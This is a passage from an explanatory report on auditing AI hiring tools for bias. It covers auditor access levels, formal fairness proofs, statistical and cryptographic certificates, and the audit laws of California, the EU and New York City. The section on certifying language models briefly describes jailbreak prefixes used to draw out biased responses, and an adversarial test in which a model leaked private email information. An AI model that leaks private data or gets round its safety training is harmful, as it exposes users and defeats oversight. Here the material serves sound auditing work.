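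The auditor could rely less on the company's word if the company committed cryptographically to one model and proved that it was using that model. In a 2024 paper, Godinot and colleagues recommend either certificates of this general kind or more than black-box access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, but not see the model's internals.

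## What access to the model's internals adds

In the audits described so far, the auditor mostly sends applications to a model and records the decisions. An auditor who can also read the code and the weights (the numbers that a model learned in training) can sometimes prove a statement about every possible application, which sampling cannot do. Such proofs work for small models, but for large ones, access to the internals helps an auditor find faults more than it helps rule them out.

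### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Switch the sex on a CV and compare decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Notice that "yes" fell from 90 to 60 percent although the decision stayed the same |
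| White-box | All weights and internal values, and the ability to retrain the model | Search for text that makes the score depend on sex |
| De facto white-box | The same analyses, run indirectly so that nobody can copy the weights | The same search, through the developer's interface |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results and details of use | Discover that the training data include few women |

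Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. Such auditors also can't separate a model from the filters around it, and a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination despite biases in its underlying reasoning. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, and so search for a rare trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. The calculation is harder for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box searches of language models are competitive.

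White-box access also lets the auditor train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from another model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no probe can tell from the chatbot's internal values whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. An auditor could look for an applicant's sex in the same way. However, the model may not use the information a probe finds, and a probe may find nothing only because it is too weak.

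In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They weigh this access against trade secrets, privacy and the auditor's limited budget. The same black-box test works on any kind of model and still works after the developer changes the training process. It also gives direct evidence about the system, whereas a skewed training set, for example, doesn't prove that the model is biased. But they agree that black-box access is sometimes not enough, for instance because it can't show what the developers intended.

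Casper and colleagues answer the trade-secret objection well. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Financial auditors already see confidential records under non-disclosure terms, and the developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors try to recruit them. The cost objection is harder to answer. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem, and a firm that audits hundreds of hiring tools can't study each one in depth.

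How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To certify an impact ratio for last year's applicants, the auditor needs a complete record of decisions but not the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues read the code at pymetrics, but Bommasani and colleagues needed the records of real applicants to find that 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. Internals matter more for claims about applications not yet submitted.

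### Proving a property of a small program

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a hiring rule that an auditor can check by hand. Under the rule, anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience gets a job offer. A proof about selection rates also needs a population model, which states how often each kind of applicant occurs. In the paper's model, college rank follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10 for both sexes. Experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5, and is independent of college rank within each sex.

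- chance of a top-five college: 0.0228 for both sexes
- chance of more than five years' experience: 0.9772 for men, 0.8413 for women
- chance of failing both conditions: 0.9772 × 0.0228 = 0.022 for men, 0.9772 × 0.1587 = 0.155 for women
- selection rates: 0.978 for men, 0.845 for women
- impact ratio for women: 0.845 ÷ 0.978 = 0.864

The model therefore meets the four-fifths rule for this population, and the result has no sampling error. The auditor can also see that the model doesn't take the applicant's sex as an input, so switching the label can't change any decision. This proves the narrow claim about disparate treatment for every possible application, whereas even 3 million test pairs with no changed decision could only limit the exceptions to about one in a million. The proof doesn't rule out stand-ins for sex, such as experience in this example.

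*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that automates this kind of proof. The user supplies the decision program, a population model and a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates. FairSquare translates the program and the population model into formulas that describe which applicants are selected. If each feature is an axis on a graph, these applicants fill a region, which the tool packs with boxes whose probabilities are easy to calculate. These boxes give a lower limit on the selection rate, and boxes packed into the region of rejected applicants give an upper limit. FairSquare adds boxes until the limits are close enough to determine whether the ratio meets the minimum.

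The FairSquare evaluation covered 13 small models that predict whether someone has a high income, each tested with three population models. A model counted as fair if its rate of high-income predictions for women was more than 0.85 times its rate for men. Within its time limits, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair, and left seven undecided. The largest decision tree had 44 conditions, and the neural networks had no more than two units in their single hidden layer.

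The verdict often depended on the population model. FairSquare proved a decision tree with 16 conditions fair when the population's features were independent, but unfair under both population models that allowed correlations. Several of the trees were unfair even though none used sex as an input.

Bastani and colleagues accepted a small chance of error in order to handle larger models. Their tool, VeriFair, draws artificial applicants from the population model and runs the decision program on them until the chance of a wrong verdict falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of one in 10 billion, it decided all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each. They also tried it on a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs, using a second network as the population model to generate the sketches. The two networks had about 16 million parameters in total. To pass, the first network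 had to recognise sketches from other countries at a rate at least 0.85 times its rate for American ones. The true ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair determined that the network failed after 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. When the researchers moved the threshold to 0.59, VeriFair had reached no verdict after 96 hours.

VeriFair needs only black-box access. It can reach such high confidence because it can draw unlimited simulated applicants from the population model, while an employer has only its real ones. But someone has to fit the population model to real data, which brings back sampling error. Suppose the women's average of 10 years in the hiring example came from the records of 30 women. Taking the standard deviation as known, the 95 percent interval for the average runs from 8.2 to 11.8 years. If the true average is 8.2 years, the impact ratio is 0.76. The proof would still be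 correct for the stated population, but the employer's applicants might come from one where the rule fails.

### Training procedures that can refuse to return a model

A developer can also build a fairness test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed procedures that split the training data in two. The procedure uses one part to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate a confidence limit on how much that model discriminates. If the limit is within the user's tolerance, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

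Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *D* is the training data, *a*(*D*) is the result of the procedure, and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. The user defines *g*, which is above zero when a model discriminates more than the tolerance allows.

One test of the new procedure used data from 43,303 students in Brazil to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The new procedure fitted a linear model and kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with approximately 95 percent probability. A version for yes-or-no predictions satisfied all five definitions of fairness tested, including demographic parity, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

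The procedure may need a lot of data before it returns a model. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes experiments in which a strict form of the procedure needed around 500,000 data points to return a model more than half the time. A form that relied on a common statistical approximation needed about 1,500. The strict form never returned a model that exceeded the tolerance.

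This guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any one model, and a run that returns no model counts as a success. If a procedure with *δ* = 0.05 returns a model in only 10 percent of runs, half of the models it returns could be unfair without violating the guarantee. A developer could also keep submitting new candidates to the same test until an unfair one passed by chance. An auditor with outside-the-box access can check the training records for repeated attempts. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data.

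A newer procedure covers models that other companies have yet to build. A vendor might convert each CV into a representation, or list of numbers, which employers then use as the input to their own models. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the demographic parity gap of any model that uses only this representation. The method trains an adversary, much like a probe, to guess applicants' sex from it. Suppose the best possible adversary guesses "woman" for 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men. Then no employer's model can have a gap above 0.10, because the decisions of a model with a larger gap could be used to guess sex more accurately than the best possible adversary does.

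Luo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with two or three prediction tasks for each. Six other methods either exceeded the tolerance in at least 10 percent of trials or predicted less accurately. But the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, and training finds only a good one. A small gap can also still violate the four-fifths rule if an employer selects few people.

### Certificates for language models

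For language models, researchers have mostly returned to black-box sampling. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that existing tools for proving properties of neural networks lose too much precision on larger models and need weights that many companies keep secret. Their method takes the model, a defined family of prompts, and a bias detector (a program that compares responses and classifies them as biased or unbiased). The resulting certificate gives lower and upper limits, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that the detector finds no bias.

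To produce the certificate, the auditor draws a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. The auditor puts the same random prefix before each prompt, collects the responses and runs the detector on them. The auditor repeats this many times and calculates a confidence interval for the share of unbiased sets. If the detector found no bias in any of 100 sets, for example, the 95 percent interval would run from 96.4 to 100 percent.

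The prefixes came from three families: random strings, mixtures of jailbreaks (text written to get around a model's safety training), and small changes to a jailbreak's internal representation. Only the last requires access to the model's internals. Prefixes from these families often drew biased responses from leading models of the time, and larger models were not consistently fairer. The tests covered stereotypes and offensive text, so they provide little evidence about hiring decisions. But an auditor could replace the jailbreaks with a family of real company descriptions and job adverts to test for the kind of gap that Karvonen and Marks found.

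The method needs only the model's responses, so it has no obvious limit on model size. However, the certificate covers only the chosen family of prompts and counts as bias only what the detector flags. If the detector misses a subtle difference in tone, the certificate will not reflect it.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for defining such families, partly so that policymakers can inspect what a certificate covers. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest attainable for deployed language models, but they also analyze each sampled prompt more deeply. A separate tool bounds the probability of a bad response across everything the model might generate, instead of checking a single response. This showed, with 95 percent confidence, that Qwen-3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing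 private email information under a family of adversarial prompts. A similar analysis of a hiring model could bound the chance of a "yes" for each applicant's name.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A company can use cryptography to prove something about a model's weights without showing them to the auditor. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't later substitute different weights that match it. The company then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model has a certain property but reveals nothing else about it.

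*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system for fully connected neural networks, a relatively simple type. *OATH* (2024) extends the approach to any classifier that produces a score, provided that someone can prove in zero knowledge that the classifier ran correctly. *OATH* was over 1,300 times faster than earlier work on neural networks and handled models with tens of millions of parameters.

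OATH also addresses the problem of a company that shows the auditor one model and uses another. The company first commits to a model and proves that it meets the fairness criterion on a set of reference data. Once the model is in use, the auditor receives commitments to people's queries and the model's answers. The auditor can later check, without seeing the answers, whether the committed model produced them and whether they were fair. The number of answers to check stays roughly constant as the total grows.

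This could let an auditor conclude much more. In the earlier example with 1,000 audited decisions, knowing that the audited model was in use reduced the largest possible gap from 0.9 to about 0.06.

The proof can still mislead if the company supplies the reference data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that a company can forge data to make its model look fair, although OATH can use real queries instead. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a limit on unfairness from the model's weights and aggregate information about the inputs, rather than from a particular dataset, but someone still has to vouch for that information. FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but Qwen-3 is about 85 times larger.

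Even a perfect proof covers only the committed model. It might show that the model gave an application a score of 0.62, but not that the recruiter followed the score, that the company recorded the applicant's sex correctly, or that the company used the model for everyone who applied.

### Why a proof needs a specification and a population

AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should make ordinary software easier to verify. An auditor could use such proofs to show, for example, that the software around a hiring model never passes the applicant's sex to the model or that it calculates impact ratios correctly.

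Making proofs easier to produce won't settle whether a model discriminates, because a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what must be true. Programmers largely agree on what it means for software to crash with a memory error, but Title VII doesn't specify which details of an application an auditor should change along with the applicant's sex. Passing or failing the four-fifths rule doesn't settle whether a practice is lawful. Whether a practice is "job-related" depends on how one measures job performance. And to prove that no equally effective alternative has less disparate impact, the auditor would have to consider every model the employer could have used.

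Courts usually decide such questions case by case, after the fact, but lawyers can write a specification. The settlement between Meta and the Justice Department was precise enough to serve as one, though a proof of compliance would not have covered anything the settlement omitted, such as disability.

A proof about adverse impact must also specify a population, but an employer learns who its applicants are only after they apply. An auditor who can read the model can reduce this problem by proving a result for a range of populations. In the hiring example, if women's average experience is at least 9.2 years and everything else about them stays the same, at least 80 percent of them receive an offer. The men's selection rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8 however much experience the men have. The auditor could put that condition in the certificate, and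 the employer could check whether its actual applicants meet it.

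## Who may attest, who pays and who is liable

Most people who rely on a bias audit can't repeat the tests or inspect the model, so they depend on the auditor's signature. The signature is evidence that the model doesn't discriminate only if the auditor would have refused to sign for one that did.

Suppose 80 of 100 vendors' models meet the criteria. If an auditor certifies all 100, the chance that a certified model meets them is 80 percent, the same as before the audit. If the auditor certifies the 80 and 5 of the 20 others, the chance rises to 80 ÷ 85, or 94 percent. If the auditor certifies the 80 and only one of the others, it is about 99 percent. Readers of a certificate seldom know these numbers. BABL AI, for example, advises unprepared companies before an audit begins, so a long list of passes could reflect good preparation or lenient auditing.

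The auditor also needs a reason to refuse to certify a model that discriminates. Suppose a client will pay $50,000 a year for the next five years if it keeps passing, so a false attestation protects $250,000 in fees. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, a purely selfish auditor will refuse only if discovery would cost it more than $5 million. At 50 percent, that threshold falls to $500,000. Most auditors are presumably more scrupulous than this, but a company whose model discriminates can look for one who will sign.

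### What keeps financial auditors honest

Financial auditing has several safeguards that deter false signatures or make them easier to discover. Many of the US rules for public companies come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. An auditor with that much consulting income at stake has a reason to avoid disputing the client's accounts.

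AI auditors have few of these supports. California's two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, supply some of them:

| Support | Audits of US public companies | AI audits under the California laws |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accountants need a state licence, and their firms must register with the PCAOB | Auditors must register from 2029, but need no exam or accreditation |
| Other services | The auditor generally can't keep the client's books or design its financial systems | The auditor can't evaluate its own work or have a relationship likely to impair its independence |
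| Inspection | The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years | The state may investigate complaints, with no routine inspections |
| Liability | Investors can sue over some false opinions, and regulators can fine or bar auditors | The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general |

Some credentials exist, such as those based on ISO/IEC 42006 or issued by ForHumanity, but they don't show that an auditor's measurements of a hiring model are correct. New York City's bias audit law has its own definition of an independent auditor.

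Liability matters especially when the people harmed are not the auditor's clients. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly registered securities can sue an accountant who certified false figures in the registration documents. The accountant is not liable if they prove they investigated reasonably. A job applicant rejected by a certified model has no comparable right under either California law. General laws on fraud or negligence might help, but the applicant would first have to learn that the certificate was wrong.

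### When the audited company pays

Pymetrics paid for the audit of its own models, and Meta paid its auditor, Guidehouse. A company that pays for its audit can also choose the auditor and drop one who objects without disclosing it, which is a greater danger than the payment itself. Somebody has to cover the cost, and payment alone doesn't make an auditor dishonest.

Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20 percent chance of passing a bad model. A company that tries them one after another has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a pass. A reader who sees only the successful audit will think the chance of a false pass was 20 percent. Financial regulators make this harder by requiring US public companies to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. A committee of independent directors must also hire the auditor and set the fee, although the company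 still pays it.

Some of the best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy.

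Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. The repeated measurements may have been at least as important.

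A similar pool could pay for bias audits. The AI developer Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators of advanced models, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

### The regress of mistrust

If readers don't trust what a company says about itself, an auditor can check it. But readers then have to trust the auditor, who may also need checking. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, called this the "regress of mistrust" in *The Audit Society* (1997). In US financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects the auditors, the SEC oversees the PCAOB, and Congress and the courts oversee the SEC.

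Adding layers of review can still help. An inspector who re-examines a few audits in detail gives every auditor a reason to be careful, and this costs much less than auditing every company twice. But each layer has to look at the evidence again. If the auditor checked only that the company had a testing policy, and the inspector checks only that the auditor filled in the right forms, nobody has looked at how the model treats applicants.

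Power also argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. These systems are easier to audit, and organisations may build them mainly to satisfy auditors. The new California laws are open to the same criticism.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as a system for evaluating whether AI models comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is narrower. A "covered AI audit" examines the controls, processes or systems that a company has put around its AI and that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

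An auditor could therefore complete an accurate covered audit by confirming that a vendor always ran its bias test before release, whatever the model's impact ratios were. A careful auditor would measure those ratios to check whether the control works, but AB 1405 does not require this or set a threshold.

The definition, read literally, may even exclude an auditor who measures only outcomes. A firm that computes impact ratios from an employer's decisions, without assessing any control, might not need to register. It is also unclear when a control is "necessary", because California law can forbid discrimination without specifying how an employer must test its model.

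The June 2026 version of SB 813 defined a covered audit to include checking whether the model itself complied with state law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have created a commission to write two levels of standards, with the advanced level requiring "demonstrable outcomes". Legislators later dropped the commission and the standards, and limited the definition to controls, processes and systems.

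#### The registry of auditors

AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must list any accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They may redact trade secrets from their procedures. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

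The auditor must give the audited company a report covering the scope, the results and their basis, any deficiencies, and any gaps in the evidence or access. Requiring the auditor to disclose gaps is useful because if the company withheld its rejected applications, the auditor would have to report it. But the auditor only has to sign a statement that the audit followed the act's requirements, not an opinion on the model or even on the controls.

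The act also does not require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it. Illinois's new law on advanced AI, which concerns catastrophic risks rather than hiring, does require large developers to publish summaries of their annual audits.

The independence rules prohibit an auditor from evaluating a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the client until their part is finished. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

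Enforcement depends largely on complaints. The agency may investigate a reported violation by a registered auditor, and can remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Removal is a serious threat to a firm that depends on covered audits for its income. But AB 1405 sets no fines and no specific penalty for auditing without registration.

Applicants and employers who never see the report will have little basis for a complaint. The auditor's staff are better placed to notice misconduct, and the act forbids the auditor to silence or punish those who report it. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, which would help an investigator check an old certificate.

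Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they comply with their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, California's accountancy board must investigate.

#### Designated verification organisations

SB 813 adds a designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and designation criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and poor records.

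Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, though the organisation may still hope that the company will hire it again the next year. It must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

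SB 813 does not require any company to use one of these organisations or undergo a covered audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Legislators were wise to drop this, because immunity would have made a false certificate far more valuable to the company and left injured people with less chance of exposing it in court.

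### The arguments over the California laws

Supporters see the laws as groundwork for later audit requirements. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, complained that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that a registry would help businesses find auditors, especially those that had never hired one. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared AI audits with financial audits, which she said had improved transparency and reduced risk in capital markets.

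The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 partly because they thought AI auditing barely existed as a profession. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they wanted certified professionals who follow clear standards, protect confidential information and face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct. The final law meets some of these conditions for a credible signature through its independence rules and the threat of removal, but it does not require auditors to be certified.

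The Chamber also objected that SB 813's proposed seven-person commission couldn't have the expertise to write standards for every industry. The legislature removed the commission in August, which answered that objection but left the agency to identify suitable standards with help from working groups.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include the hiring-software vendor Workday and the accounting firm EY, still opposed SB 813 after that change. It argued that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed auditing. It pointed out that the bill required no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of an applicant's methods. It also feared that companies would buy supposedly voluntary audits to defend themselves in court.

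The criticism of the qualifications is convincing because the final law doesn't require the agency to test whether an applicant can find a biased model. It only requires the agency to consider the applicant's expertise and independence. The agency could test this ability by giving applicants several models with planted disparities, much as an auditor might test a developer's release procedure.

The group would prefer that companies adopt risk management programs and conduct impact assessments of their own systems' likely harms. These may well help a company find problems, but they are weaker than third-party audits because no outsider can withhold approval. The Business Software Alliance (2025) had also objected that AI auditing lacked standards and resources. That is a reason not to rely heavily on audits yet, but a registry and working groups might help supply them.

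### Self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act classes many hiring systems as high-risk, but generally leaves their assessment to the provider, the company that develops them or has them developed. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas on the act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses follow "internal control", which involves no notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority). Employment is one of the seven, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. Some biometric systems do need an outside assessor.

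The procedure, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify its quality management system and use its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the act's requirements. The provider must also check that the system's design and development process matches the documentation. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

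The result is a company's claim about itself, so it is not an attestation. It can still be somewhat informative, because authorities can investigate the provider and impose fines if the claim is false. The European Commission can require outside assessment for employment systems, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms.

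The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and national assessment arrangements. It changes the procedure for AI in regulated products but does not change the self-assessment rule for employment systems. It also extends an exceptional permission to employers and others who use high-risk systems, allowing them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, neither the provider nor an outside auditor could calculate an impact ratio by ethnic group.

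### Whether the comparison with financial auditing holds

Supporters of AI audits can reply that financial auditing also sometimes fails but is still useful. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because inspectors often choose risky audits, and accounts can be correct even when the audit was poor.

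There is also good evidence that audits have a benefit. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) studied private US companies, many of which can choose whether to have an audit. Audited companies paid significantly lower interest rates, and lenders gave more weight to their accounts when setting those rates. Audited figures also predicted a company's future cash flows better. Better-run companies may be more likely to choose an audit, which could explain part of the difference in interest rates, but the better predictions suggest that audited accounts were more informative.

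This supports a comparison with AI audits only if readers can eventually learn which auditors were wrong. Lenders find out when a borrower with healthy-looking accounts fails to pay. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the bankruptcy of its client Enron exposed Enron's accounts and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. A biased hiring model causes no such visible event. Rejected applicants rarely know how the model treated anyone else, and researchers needed records of about four million applications to find the disparities at pymetrics.

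As the Gujarat experiment suggests, a regulator could provide the missing feedback by checking a few randomly chosen certified models each year. It could recompute the impact ratios from the employers' records and compare them with the auditors' figures. Neither California law requires such checks.

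## What New York City's required bias audits have shown

Unlike the California laws, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since used the published figures to examine how mandatory bias audits work in practice.

### What the law requires

The law covers automated tools that employers use to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion, mainly for jobs based in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The employer is responsible for meeting these requirements even if a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit.

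The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies what auditors must calculate. If a tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and must state how many people had an unknown sex or race. The rule doesn't require a margin of error or any figures on age or disability.

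The law also sets no passing score. In one of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.92. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish these results and keep using the tool. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

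No one who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool can audit it. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or vendor or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Auditors don't need the city's approval.

### Who publishes an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

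These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same model alongside an interview and a work sample. The first gives the model's score a weight of 40 percent and the other two criteria 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally and doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see these weights. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when the public can't tell whether an employer is violating the law or is exempt from it.

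An employer might also commission an audit and not publish a bad result, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Selective publication could make the published results look better than audit results overall. The students' search found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 percent of which were above 0.8. But suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 30 of the good audits and two of the bad ones are published, 94 percent of the published audits will look good, compared with 60 percent of all the audits.

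Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and studied the public comments on the draft rules. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law let companies select favourable data.

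Gerchick and colleagues then made the largest collection of the audits so far. They searched for about 18 months, until early November 2024, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and job separately. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although over 98 percent of these companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the difference doesn't measure non-compliance.

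DCWP appears to keep no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, and so to add no new evidence.

### The published ratios

In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 percent of audits would have at least one low ratio.

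Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others had no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance produced many of them. In the rule's example of a tool that screens CVs, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

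Many reports also contained errors or departed from the rules. A correctly calculated impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. In 54 percent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, mostly because one firm, DCI Consulting Group, combined data in a way that sometimes made a group without the highest rate the basis for comparison. Some selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. In 86 percent of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer started using the tool, although the law requires that date. They couldn't find the job in 62 percent.

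### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The most serious problem was missing demographic data. In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, so the published results describe only those who answered the demographic questions.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between

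*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. To get limits for the impact ratio, the researchers divide both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold constant.

The rule's CV-screening example shows how much missing demographic data can change an impact ratio. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio for Black applicants is (170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 = 0.27 and the impact ratio would be 0.51.

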